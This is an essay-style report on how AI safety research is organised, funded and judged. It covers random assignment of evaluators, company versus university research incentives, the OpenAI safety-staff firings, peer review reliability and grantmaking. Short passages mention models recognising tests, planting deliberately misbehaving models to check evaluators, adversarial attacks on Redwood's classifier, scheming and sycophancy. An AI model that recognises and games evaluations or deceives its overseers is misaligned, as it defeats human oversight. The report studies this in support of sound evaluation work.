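The small number of evaluators is one difficulty. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full-time on frontier AI safety evaluation at specialist nonprofits and government institutes. Many organizations also specialize, so an administrator who needs a deception test might have only four organizations to choose from. Assigning studies at random across all evaluators would be fair, but it could give a deception study to a biosecurity group that lacks the expertise to do it.

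With so few candidates, even a limited right to object would give the company back much of its choice. Suppose one of the four evaluators is lenient. If the company can't reject anyone, it gets that evaluator 25% of the time. If it can reject one evaluator and have the administrator draw again from the other three, the chance rises to 50%, and with two rejections it rises to 75%. Companies have good reasons to object to some people, since unreleased models are valuable and a leak could be dangerous. The administrator could screen evaluators for security before the draw, so that companies wouldn't need a veto.

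Access would be harder to fix, because a company that can't choose its evaluator can still limit the evaluator to three days, a slow connection and a small part of one training run. The pool would therefore need standard terms for access, and preferably a legal duty on companies to provide it. If companies could decline to take part, the ones with the most to hide would probably do so, and random assignment would apply only to the rest.

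A pool would also remove a source of feedback. Companies that choose their own evaluators can drop one for being too honest, but they can also drop one for misunderstanding the model or wasting engineers' time. Under random assignment, a careless evaluator would get as much work as a careful one unless the administrator could tell them apart.

Gujarat's administrators could do this because engineers could measure the smoke again. In AI, a second team could rerun a sample of tests on the same version of a model, which would expose false reporting and many careless mistakes. But if the model recognized the tests, both teams might get the same wrong result. The administrator would do better to include some models secretly trained to misbehave in a known way, and pay evaluators more for catching them, much like the accuracy bonus in the experiment's second year. An evaluator that finds the planted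 faults could still miss others.

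## University laboratories and company research teams: who chooses the question

Drawing evaluators at random would stop AI companies from picking their own testers, but someone would still have to decide what to study. University researchers mostly decide this for themselves. A company can tell its researchers what to work on and decide whether outsiders can read the results.

### Freedom as part of the pay

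In Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein's model (*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, 2008), universities are useful because scientists will accept less money if they can choose what to work on. Economists usually justify university research by pointing out that a company can't keep all the benefits of a basic discovery, so it invests too little. The model leaves that problem out by assuming that a company can own an idea at any stage.

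The model follows one line of research through several stages, all of which have to succeed before the result is worth anything. It makes these assumptions:

- A scientist can follow a practical strategy, which completes the stage with probability p, or an alternative that may be more fun but does nothing for the project.
- Nobody knows in advance which strategy the scientist will prefer. With probability α, it is the practical one.
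- A university lets scientists choose, and pays them R, which is what they could earn in another profession.
- A company makes everyone follow the practical strategy. Scientists who would have preferred the alternative suffer a loss worth z, and since this happens with probability 1 − α, the company has to pay R + (1 − α)z.

Suppose researchers want to turn a theory about how training produces deception into a working detector. This takes three stages, each with a 0.5 chance of success if someone works on it, and the finished detector is worth 100. A scientist costs a company 12 per stage and a university only 2, but the academic works on the useful line with a probability of just 0.6. The university's chance of completing a stage is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. (These figures correspond to R = 2 and z = 25.)

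The calculation starts from the last stage, because the value of finishing one stage depends on what the next is worth.

| Stage | Value of success | In the company | In the university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 100 | 0.5 × 100 − 12 = 38 | 0.3 × 100 − 2 = 28 |
| Middle | 38 | 0.5 × 38 − 12 = 7 | 0.3 × 38 − 2 = 9.4 |
| First | 9.4 | 0.5 × 9.4 − 12 = −7.3 | 0.3 × 9.4 − 2 = 0.82 |

At the last stage, success is valuable enough to justify paying extra for someone who will concentrate on it. At the first stage, success only makes it possible to attempt the middle stage, and that opportunity is worth less than a company scientist's salary. In general, the company does better when p times the value of success is greater than z, which here means when success is worth more than 50.

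Neither organization should do the whole project alone, because the first stage would be worth −8.5 if the company did all three stages and −0.08 if the university did. If the university sells the idea to the company after the first stage instead of the second, the value of starting falls from 0.82 to 0.1. If all salaries were 0.2 higher, a funder who expected such an early sale would be right not to start the project.

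In the model so far, money spent on an academic who works on something else is wasted. Aghion and colleagues also consider a version in which this other work can open up new lines of research. If those are worth 10 on average, the company becomes the better choice only when success is worth more than 70, instead of 50. They mention a study in which only one of 49 companies backed by venture capital changed its main line of business, but they call this suggestive and hardly a sharp test.

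Companies can offer some freedom. 3M and Google, for example, have let certain employees spend a day a week on their own interests. But a company can't promise not to interfere later, and its managers have more reason to interfere as the payoff gets closer. University administrators don't earn more when a project makes money, so they have little reason to learn enough about it to give orders.

This suggests that the nondistribution constraint has a benefit that has little to do with cheating, because it gives a nonprofit's leaders less financial reason to override their researchers. Glaeser described staff as taking the freedom to follow their own interests at the nonprofit's expense. Here that freedom is part of their compensation, and granting it can be worthwhile for the organization early in a project.

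### What the model leaves out

The pay gap in the example is much larger than the one in the best evidence Aghion and colleagues cite. A 2004 study by Stern compared the job offers each new biology PhD received and found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20–30% less.

That gap may be too small for the theory to work. αz must be greater than R for a university to be able to start projects that a company can't. If academics choose the useful line 60% of the time, this condition holds only if companies pay at least 67% more than universities. If companies pay only 25% more, academics have to choose the useful line more than 80% of the time.

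Aghion and colleagues reply that Stern could observe only people who were willing to consider both kinds of job. Someone who would refuse to work for a company at any salary never appears in the data, and only a university can hire them. The basic model also leaves out the supervisors that companies have to pay. AI companies may well pay far more than 25% above university salaries, but it's hard to say how much of the difference compensates for lost freedom and how much comes from competition for scarce skills.

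AI safety researchers may also differ from other scientists, because many chose the field out of worry about AI and might want to do the practical work anyway. If so, α is close to 1, and the university and the company get nearly the same results for nearly the same money.

The model leaves out computing costs. In the example, adding a computing bill of 0.6 per stage, less than a third of the academic's salary, would make the first stage not worth starting. The margin is thin because of the figures chosen, but real computing bills can be far larger than salaries. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the center of AI research has already moved to private laboratories because they have the data, computing power and engineers.

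Access to unreleased models could also change the order of the stages. Aghion and colleagues show that university work should always come before company work, even if some stages are much harder than others. But they assume that a scientist doing the practical work is equally likely to succeed in either place. Suppose academics can't see the newest models, and their chance of success at the middle stage falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The university's value for that stage then drops to about 4.8, so the company, with a value of 7, becomes the better place for it.

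Some early research might have to begin inside a company. For example, researchers may need to watch a large training run to find out how training produces scheming, and academic freedom doesn't give them access to one.

Leaving out the usual argument for public funding also matters more for safety than for drugs. A company can sell a drug, but most of the benefit of a deception detector may go to people who aren't the company's customers. In the example, the company will do the last stage only if it can capture at least 24 of the 100. If it can't, and nobody pays it to do the work, the university has to finish the project itself, which makes the first stage worth −0.08.

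### What academics and company researchers get rewarded for

Universities influence what academics work on, although the basic model assumes that academics do what they enjoy. *Bridging Boundaries* (Menking, Elswah et al., 2025) describes the incentives in trust and safety, the study of how people use the internet to cause harm. Academics in this field advance by making original contributions, which universities judge by publications, citations, grants and invitations to prestigious societies. Company researchers get raises and shares for meeting targets, such as the number of studies per quarter or the effect of their research on users and revenue.

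If AI safety works the same way, universities and companies will neglect some of the same work. Suppose someone needs to rerun a published deception test on six more models and read 2,000 transcripts. An assistant professor might get a minor paper out of this in a year when the university expects a major one. At a company, the result might not change any product. In the three-stage example, the first stage stops being worthwhile if academics become only a little less interested in the useful line, with α falling from 0.6 to 0.5.

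Aghion and colleagues think mild incentives can help. A modest prize for practical work will attract academics who only slightly prefer other work, while those with a strong preference can carry on as before. A prize big enough to attract everyone would cost more than hiring people at a company and telling them what to do. Aghion and colleagues leave open whether rewarding citations directs scientists to useful work or just encourages fads.

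Many university researchers also have less freedom than they have in the model. Aghion and colleagues see their theory as a reason for tenure, because a university that grants a permanent job is promising not to interfere. A researcher in a one-year post, like the one at Berkeley's CHAI, has no such promise and could reasonably choose a low-risk topic that will produce a paper by spring. In AI safety laboratories that depend on grants, professors have most of the freedom, and even they need a topic that a donor will support.

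### What the two groups publish

The most detailed comparison of topics comes from Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. This category is broader than AI safety research as this report has used the term so far, because it includes bias, privacy and factual errors.

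The company sample covers Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The university sample covers Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington. A keyword search picked out possible safety papers. An OpenAI language model then checked them and put each into one of eight categories, using only the title and abstract. For most comparisons, each institution gets credit for a paper in proportion to its share of the authors.

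Companies concentrate on alignment and on testing, mostly before a model's release. Research on ethics and bias now comes almost entirely from universities. Safety and reliability account for 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety and reliability work is also more influential, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for it than any of the six universities.

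Strauss and colleagues also searched for eight high-stakes areas that come up once people are using a model. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of each group's generative AI research. The numbers by area, which include some overlap, are:

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 |
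| Accuracy, such as hallucinations and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Effects on behavior, such as flattery and persuasion | 16 | 6 |
| Advertising, hiring and other commercial uses | 16 | 5 |
| Disclosure and auditing | 15 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

The 4% and 6% are shares of all generative AI papers, including those that have nothing to do with safety. Judging by the other figures Strauss and colleagues report, these areas make up roughly a sixth of the safety papers. The keyword search could also have missed relevant work, such as a paper about chatbots that give patients bad advice, since the search terms for medicine included hospitals, clinicians and health insurance.

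The count is also getting old. It found very little research on the safety of AI agents, which have since become central to the work of METR and Apollo. An updated count might show a different balance of topics, especially at the companies.

### Distortion or a sensible division of labor?

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and a philosophy that emphasizes unlikely but catastrophic risks. They argue that companies have good reasons not to study harms that could hurt sales or be used against them in court.

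The companies' focus on alignment fits the model of academic freedom, which predicts that they will do the research closest to the market, meaning closest to a payoff. Alignment research pays off quickly because it makes a model more useful. According to Strauss and colleagues, this work helped to make the products of Anthropic and OpenAI successful. A study showing that a released chatbot makes lonely users more dependent on it might never earn the company anything, even though it comes later in the product's life.

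The accuracy papers fit this explanation. Across all topics, companies publish a little over 40 papers for every 100 from universities, but on accuracy they publish 86. Customers notice invented facts and broken code and will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, but they are less likely to complain about a model that flatters them.

Specialization can be sensible. Companies can study a model before its release and most outsiders can't, so we should expect companies to do a lot of that work. Someone who thinks a future AI could escape human control might also consider alignment the most important topic, whatever the companies' motives for studying it. A count of papers can't show which topics matter most, because that depends on how likely and how serious one thinks each harm is.

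Universities do only a little to fill the gaps that companies leave, though, so this doesn't look like a good division of labor. In the group on behavior, none of the 16 university papers or six company papers covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. University researchers have no sales to protect, so commercial self-interest can't fully explain the omission.

Limited access to data is probably part of the reason some questions go unanswered. Companies have records of how people use their products but also have a reason not to publish what those records show, and the university researchers who would gladly publish it rarely get to see them. A question can therefore go unanswered even if both groups agree that it's important.

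Papers also leave out unpublished research, so a company with no papers on addiction may never have studied it, or may have ten internal reports. The first case calls for more research, and the second for permission to release the reports. An outsider could tell which case applies only with a full list of the company's projects, like the FDA's list of drug trials.

### What an employer can stop

Some company researchers say that the limits go beyond the choice of topic. Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues cite a news report suggesting that the company might be holding back research for competitive reasons, but they add that it was also changing from a research laboratory into the home of Google's Gemini products, so its researchers may have had other work to do.

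DeepMind's employment contracts barred staff from criticizing the company, even after they left, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, which summarizes a November 2026 Washington Post report. Researchers petitioned to have the clause removed. Google replied that it had always encouraged open discussion of safety and didn't plan to enforce the clause against former employees. It had begun to drop the clause from new contracts but had not changed the old ones.

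A clause like this can deter former staff from speaking even if nobody enforces it. A former researcher who wants to publish a blog post about a weak safety test might win in court, but would have to consider the cost of a lawyer and the chance that Google changes its mind. Google would lose very little by removing the clause from old contracts if it really has no plan to use it. A day after the A.V. Club's article, Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, credited Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, with helping to force a reversal on gagging former staff. Liguori's complaint was about Google's cloud contract with Israel, which suggests that such a clause can affect speech on many subjects.

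Google can also change a team's independence by moving it. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google was moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into its global affairs division. Critics feared that the team would lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. The move might put some distance between the team and product deadlines, but it would also take the team further from the people who build the models.

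### The firings at OpenAI

The most serious dispute began on October 1, 2026, when news came out that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff members, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine it independently.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports competing explanations for the firings. Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, but he said "talking to METR was my job". Wang said that OpenAI fired her over her access to an executive's email, which she had received for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove. Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety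 ahead of its near-term interests.

OpenAI said the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information and shown a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said an internal investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas.

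Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI may have legal or privacy reasons to withhold the details, and the researchers naturally want people to believe their version. Companies also need some rules about confidential information.

The effect on other employees depends less on who is right. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the company's norms at the time, and that people were still working out the policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way. If that is true, a colleague who wants to send METR an unflattering graph can't be sure whether doing so is part of the job or grounds for dismissal, so the sensible choice is to keep quiet. Korbak, Wang and Balesni ask OpenAI to spell out how employees may work with outside safety groups, which would help even if all three dismissals were justified.

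The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals as a reason to end METR's work or to give outside auditors less access. OpenAI did not end that work, and METR later became one of its embedded assessors. The concern about access is harder to dismiss, because Apollo complained in December about the scope of its own assessment.

Balesni had also been working on commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning readable enough to monitor. Such a commitment could rule out a more capable model design, so it involves both safety research and a major product decision. The model of academic freedom predicts that managers will pay closest attention to research like this, because so much money depends on it. This suggests that safety researchers will have the least freedom where their work could affect a company most, though it doesn't show why OpenAI dismissed anyone.

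Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have also sought significant control over outside evaluators' publications because they worry about trade secrets. An outside researcher at least keeps their job if a company objects to a finding.

Researchers inside a company have some power because they are hard to replace. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes elite researchers leading a rebellion at their own companies. But this power belongs mainly to people whom other companies would hire immediately. A junior researcher whose visa depends on the job has much less of it.

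### Findings that companies published anyway

Companies do publish research that makes their own methods look bad. Strauss and colleagues point to Anthropic's work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One paper found that models favor agreeable, well-written answers over better ones, probably because they learn from human ratings and people often prefer flattery that sounds convincing. Another found that more reinforcement learning can make some problems worse, for example by giving models stronger political views.

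These results were awkward for Anthropic because training on human feedback had helped make AI assistants successful. Google DeepMind staff have also published tests in which persuasion was the highest of the four risks they scored.

This is good evidence that company researchers can sometimes publish bad news. But such papers may harm a company less than they seem to. If every developer trains its models on human ratings, a flaw in that method gives customers no reason to switch to a competitor. The company also gains a reputation for honesty, which helps it hire researchers who care about safety.

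A tougher test would be a finding that hurts one company much more than its competitors, such as evidence that its chatbot is unusually addictive or that it copied protected books. The five companies together published only two papers on copyright in more than five years, while AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits. Their lawyers may have had good reasons for this, since a published study could become evidence in court. Whatever the reason, the people with the best information about the problem are the least likely to share it with the public.

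### Industry ties at universities

Universities have commercial interests too. The Bayh-Dole Act of 1980 let US universities patent discoveries made with federal money. Aghion and colleagues cite figures showing that patents going to university scientists grew from 500 in 1982 to more than 3,100 in 1998. A university office that earns money from patents might sell an idea as soon as a company makes an offer. In the three-stage example, that mistake cut the value of the first stage from 0.82 to 0.1.

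In AI safety, a university laboratory may need a company's data or computing power more than its money. Menking and colleagues say that academics in trust and safety often lack direct access to data and have to spend a lot of time and resources arranging partnerships. Grants are also hard to win, as the US National Science Foundation generally funds fewer than 30% of applications. A company that offers a laboratory free use of its models can therefore influence what the laboratory studies without funding its research.

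According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships with AI companies typically limit access tightly and require the company's approval to publish. A tenured professor who signs such an agreement still can't be fired for choosing the wrong topic, but can't publish the results of that project without the company's permission.

Joint posts, in which a professor also works part-time at a company, combine the advantages and problems of both. The professor sees unreleased models and can bring that experience back to students, but may have to keep the most important parts secret. The professor also has an obvious incentive to avoid topics that would embarrass the company. The comparison by Strauss and colleagues can't show how common or influential these posts are, because it gives each author only one affiliation. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly little joint authorship between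 companies and universities, but noted that researchers constantly move between the two. A doctoral student who hopes to work at Google in two years may be reluctant to criticize it now, even without taking any of its money.

Chesterman and Loy think universities should stop trying to compete with companies on the most advanced AI and instead judge the quality of research, check whether others can reproduce it, and act as a counterweight to private interests. This would make good use of tenure, since a permanent job protects someone who publishes an unwelcome correction. But universities would have to promote people for checking other researchers' work, and at the moment they mostly reward original contributions.

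Strauss and colleagues propose changing who controls the data by having companies provide secure access, with privacy protections, to records of how their systems behave in use. Approved academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. The law would protect companies that share records and researchers who investigate them.

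If the law required this, a laboratory could study a chatbot's effect on lonely users without asking the company that sells it. Companies would still have some influence, because they decide what their systems record. The records come from products already in use, so researchers would still need permission to study a model before its release.

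## How the quality of research is judged

Someone has to judge the quality of research before a university promotes a researcher or a donor renews a grant. Peer reviewers judge it when they advise a conference or journal on which papers to publish. Grantmakers, people who try to repeat the experiments, users of the results and public critics also judge it, and each group sees a different part of the work.

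| Judge | What they see | How long a verdict takes | How researchers can game it | Effect on funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviewers | The finished paper | Months | Write for reviewers' tastes, resubmit until someone accepts | Indirect, through jobs and grant applications |
| Grantmakers | Plans, people, sometimes unpublished results | Months for a new grant, years to see what came of it | Propose what the grantmaker already likes | Direct |
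| Replicators | Data, code and models, if the researchers share them | Weeks to years | Withhold the materials | Little, unless a funder takes notice |
| Users | Whether a tool or method works for them | Days for software, years for an idea | Polish the parts that users notice | Direct if they pay, otherwise weak |
| Public critics | Whatever is public, and what insiders tell them | Often years after the work began | Publish too little to criticize | Only if funders read the criticism and agree |

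### Two committees, one paper

NeurIPS is a leading machine learning conference, and a paper there helps a researcher's career. In 2014 and 2021, the organizers sent a random 10% of submissions to two committees that worked separately. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, revisit it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues describe the larger 2021 repeat in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

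| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the experiment | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Both rejected, or the researchers withdrew the paper | 101 | 580 |
| Share of accepted papers that the other committee rejected | About half | 50.6% |

Random selection would have led the 2021 committees to disagree on about 35% of papers. They disagreed on fewer, but were still closer to chance than to full agreement. They agreed least about which papers were outstanding. One set of committees chose 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. A prize or prominent slot at a conference is therefore weak evidence that a paper is better than the others there.

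Many of the disagreements were harmless, since it matters little if a conference picks the wrong one of two decent papers. When the organizers surveyed the senior reviewers behind the split decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper. But sometimes one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had wanted to accept had fatal flaws, and the organizers rejected them. Missing such flaws is more serious, because a hospital that relies on a flawed deception test could be harmed.

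Reviewers can miss such flaws because they mostly just read the paper. The 2021 review form let them call themselves "fairly confident" in an assessment even if they had not carefully checked the math or other details. The process took four months, and the reviewers were unpaid.

Researchers can also improve their chances by resubmitting. A paper that one committee had rejected, or that its authors had withdrawn, had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other committee. If each further submission had the same chance, 48% of these papers would be accepted somewhere within four more tries. The real figure would be lower, since the worst papers would be rejected every time. More than a third of the papers that NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared in other good venues.

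Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' scores with later citations. Among the 414 papers that the conference accepted in 2014, scores had no significant correlation with the number of citations seven years later. Among 680 rejected papers that they could trace, higher scores went with more citations. They conclude that the reviewers were good at spotting weak papers but poor at telling which of the better ones would matter.

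These experiments cover machine learning in general, so they can't show how well reviewers judge alignment research. One example suggests that reviewers may accept an alignment paper for reasons other than progress toward its safety goal. In 2022 NeurIPS accepted a paper by Redwood Research, an alignment nonprofit founded in 2021. Redwood had tried to train a language model never to describe an injury, whatever text an attacker gave it. Redwood's staff later wrote that they "fell well short" of this target and that the model still failed on ordinary random samples. An academic who advised the project thought the reviewers had mainly liked that people, rather than a formula, defined what counted as a failure. The reviewers may have been right to accept the paper, but a donor would have been wrong to take the acceptance as a sign that the safety goal was within reach.

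### Noise, and what averaging can't remove

Adding reviewers makes a verdict more stable. Suppose a single reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.3, meaning that two reviewers' scores for the same papers have a correlation of 0.3. The average of k reviewers then has a reliability of

0.3k ÷ (1 + 0.3(k − 1))

Three reviewers give 0.9 ÷ 1.6 = 0.56, and ten give 3 ÷ 3.7 = 0.81.

The figure of 0.3 is realistic for NeurIPS, which aimed for at least three reviewers per paper. The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.55 in 2014 and almost 0.59 in 2021, close to the 0.56 in the example. If scores follow a bell curve and a conference accepts the top 23%, a reliability of 0.56 means a second panel would choose only about half of the papers the first panel chose, as happened at NeurIPS. With ten reviewers per paper, the second panel would still reject about a third of the first panel's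 choices.

Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 scores suggests that individual reviewers are more reliable than this. After they corrected for some reviewers being more generous than others, about half of the remaining variation came from opinions that reviewers shared. That would make a single reviewer's reliability 0.5 and the reliability of an average of three 0.75, which is well above what the two committees achieved. The gap may arise because reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and come to share some of each other's mistakes.

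Agreement between reviewers doesn't make them correct. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both accept the papers with the most references. The committees would agree perfectly but choose badly. Some disagreement can be useful, because it gives unfashionable papers a chance with some reviewers.

The 0.3 in the example could combine 0.1 from the quality of the research and 0.2 from a taste that all reviewers share but that is unrelated to quality, such as a liking for famous coauthors. The other 0.7 is each reviewer's own noise. The correlation between the average of k reviewers' scores and the quality of the research would then be the square root of 0.1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/k).

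| Reviewers | Correlation with a second panel | Correlation with real quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Increasing a panel from three reviewers to ten removes a lot of noise but improves its judgment of quality much less. Even an unlimited number of reviewers would only reach 0.58, because averaging can't remove a mistake they all make.

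Alignment researchers can easily make the same mistakes, since they often have the same training, read the same forums and depend on the same donors. If they all wrongly assume that a model can't recognize a certain test, a panel of ten is as likely as a panel of three to approve an experiment that relies on that assumption. Adding a reviewer from another field might improve a review more than adding several insiders, even if it lowers the panel's measured agreement.

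### Do grant scores predict good research?

Grantmakers have a harder job than peer reviewers because they judge research before anyone has done it. The best evidence on how well they do comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of medical research, where about 200 expert committees score proposals. In 2015 two economists published an analysis of 137,215 projects NIH funded between 1980 and 2008.

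The economists found that the committees had learned something from the proposals that they could not have gotten from the applicants' résumés. They compared grants that the same committee had scored in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. After these adjustments, a score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points on a 100-point scale) was still associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer related patents.

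Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, used the same data and reached a gloomier conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants in the best 20 percentiles, because by then NIH seldom funded anything worse. Within this group, scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half of these grants, a grant from the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of funding, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

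These results are compatible. Proposals with better scores do better on average, but individual projects vary so much that the score is a poor predictor for any one of them. The median grant led to 116 citations, while the mean was 291 because a few projects were cited extremely often. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of proposals and choose the winners from them at random. They note that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for one of its programs.

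Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that the usual practice of averaging reviewers' scores also works against unusual ideas, because such ideas seldom get high marks from everybody. Suppose three reviewers each give a safe proposal 7 out of 10, and give a strange one 10, 9 and 1. The safe proposal wins with an average of 7 against 6.7, although two of the three reviewers preferred the strange one. A funder of alignment research might want to re-examine proposals that divide its reviewers, since nobody knows yet which approach will work. But the reviewer who gave the 1 may be the only one who noticed a fatal flaw.

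The NIH evidence has two gaps that matter for alignment. It covers only funded projects, so it can't show whether the committees turned down excellent proposals. It also measures success by publications, citations and patents, and an alignment paper could receive hundreds of citations even if its method fails on the next generation of models.

A safety grantmaker would also have trouble repeating the analysis with its own records. If its scores had a correlation of 0.1 with later success, roughly what Fang and colleagues found among the better proposals, it would need almost 800 grants to have a good chance of detecting the relationship. A funder with 100 grants could find no pattern and still not know whether its scores predicted success. It would probably learn more from studying a few failed projects closely and asking what it had believed about them at the start.

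### Longer grants and tolerance for failure

If reviewers are bad at predicting which project will succeed, a funder could give good researchers more time and judge them later. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tested this idea by comparing biologists under two kinds of funding. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a US research charity, supports people instead of projects. It tolerates early failure, rewards long-term success, and lets its scientists change direction. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health have shorter review cycles and more definite goals, and a scientist whose project fails may not get another grant.

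Azoulay and colleagues compared how the output of HHMI scientists and NIH-funded scientists with similar records changed after the HHMI appointments. The HHMI scientists published roughly 40% more papers than the comparison predicted, and about twice as many in the most cited 1%. They also moved into new topics more often and produced more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before the appointment. This is consistent with their taking more risks.

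HHMI did not choose its scientists at random, though. It tries to pick people who are about to do great work, and its selectors may have known things that don't appear in a publication record. The appointment also brings money and prestige, so the comparison can't show how much of the benefit came from tolerance for failure. The increase in flops is some evidence against the simplest objection, that HHMI just chose better scientists, because better scientists should not have had more failures than their peers.

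The result may not apply to a new alignment group. HHMI's scientists had already succeeded in a field where other laboratories can usually tell, after a few years, whether a discovery was real. A donor who gives an unproven team five years of freedom may not know at the end whether the team took a brave risk that failed or just did poor work. Long grants do protect researchers who want to publish bad news, but someone still has to judge the research.

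### Repeating the work and using it

Researchers who repeat an experiment can check things that a reader has to take on trust. Another team might repeat an alignment experiment in a few weeks if the data, code and model are public, but if the model is unreleased, the team needs the developer's permission to use it and may never get it.

Machine learning conferences encourage researchers to share what others need to replicate their work. In 2021 NeurIPS introduced a checklist on which researchers state, among other things, whether their paper includes the code and data needed to reproduce its main results. They can answer no and explain why. Beygelzimer and colleagues answered no for their own experiment on peer review because the review records contain personal information. That is a good reason, but without the records outsiders can't fully verify the best evidence on how well NeurIPS reviews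 papers.

People who replicate research make mistakes too. In 2019 Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate, announced a replication of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but the replica turned out to be weaker than even the smallest official version. Leahy later corrected the claim publicly, explaining that the code for measuring the replica's performance had a flaw and that some training data had gotten into the test data. Other people could examine the replica because Leahy had released code and models. A claim that a private safety test had failed to replicate would be much harder to check.

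For alignment work, existing schemes mostly cover the conditions of a test, not whether its result is reliable. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, can help readers see how much access the evaluators had, but it doesn't require a second team to test the same model.

Users of research judge it differently, by whether it helps them do something. They can find this out in a day for software, but ideas take longer, and users may disagree about them. In 2022 Conjecture, an alignment start-up in London, published an essay that described language models as simulators, which can play many characters without being any of them. Some newcomers to the field found this helpful. Conjecture acknowledged in a retrospective that more experienced researchers, who already had their own intuitions about such models, did not.

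Popularity with users is also a poor measure of safety. EleutherAI, which Leahy helped found, released open language models partly so that more people could do alignment research. Academics used them to study how models store facts, but a company also used them to sell access to language models, which did nothing for safety. Sales are a similarly poor measure because they reflect only what customers notice.

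### How a funder judged Redwood

Grantmakers make the most consequential judgment of most safety research. At Coefficient Giving, an employee called a grant investigator looks into a proposal and recommends a grant, and others approve it. Many grant investigators have friends or former colleagues at the organizations they assess. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* says that such ties can give investigators useful information but can also bias them.

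Each investigator has to keep a list of relevant relationships, including relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors, and update it at least once a year. The legal team then recommends how to handle each conflict. Sometimes the investigator only has to disclose the conflict to the people who approve the grant. In more serious cases, an independent reviewer assesses the proposal or the investigator withdraws from it. The policy also discourages employees from sitting on grantees' boards and suggests they attend as observers or give detailed feedback instead.

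These rules should help with favoritism, but less with shared assumptions, because a reviewer with no friends at an organization may still hold the same beliefs as its founders. A second opinion also removes only some of the noise. If the investigator and the reviewer are each as reliable as the reviewer in the earlier example, their combined reliability is 0.46. They may well do better, since someone who spends weeks on a grant learns more than someone who reads a paper in an afternoon. Small fields also have few qualified people without ties, and the policy takes the availability of other reviewers into account.

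Redwood Research illustrates both the advantages and the risks of being close to a funder. By early 2023 it had received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) for its own research and an office it ran for the wider field. One of Open Philanthropy's chief executives sat on Redwood's board. Another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and many of the funder's employees worked in Redwood's office.

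Two anonymous researchers described the connections between Open Philanthropy and Redwood in March 2023, in the first of their *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the Effective Altruism Forum. One had more than four years of experience in technical AI safety, and the other was more junior. They thought the connections might have kept Open Philanthropy from judging Redwood impartially. They also thought Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers, had grown before it had a clear research plan, and had published too little for its funding. They estimated that Redwood had about 3.5 times the annual funding of Berkeley's CHAI, although the two had similar numbers of people working on alignment.

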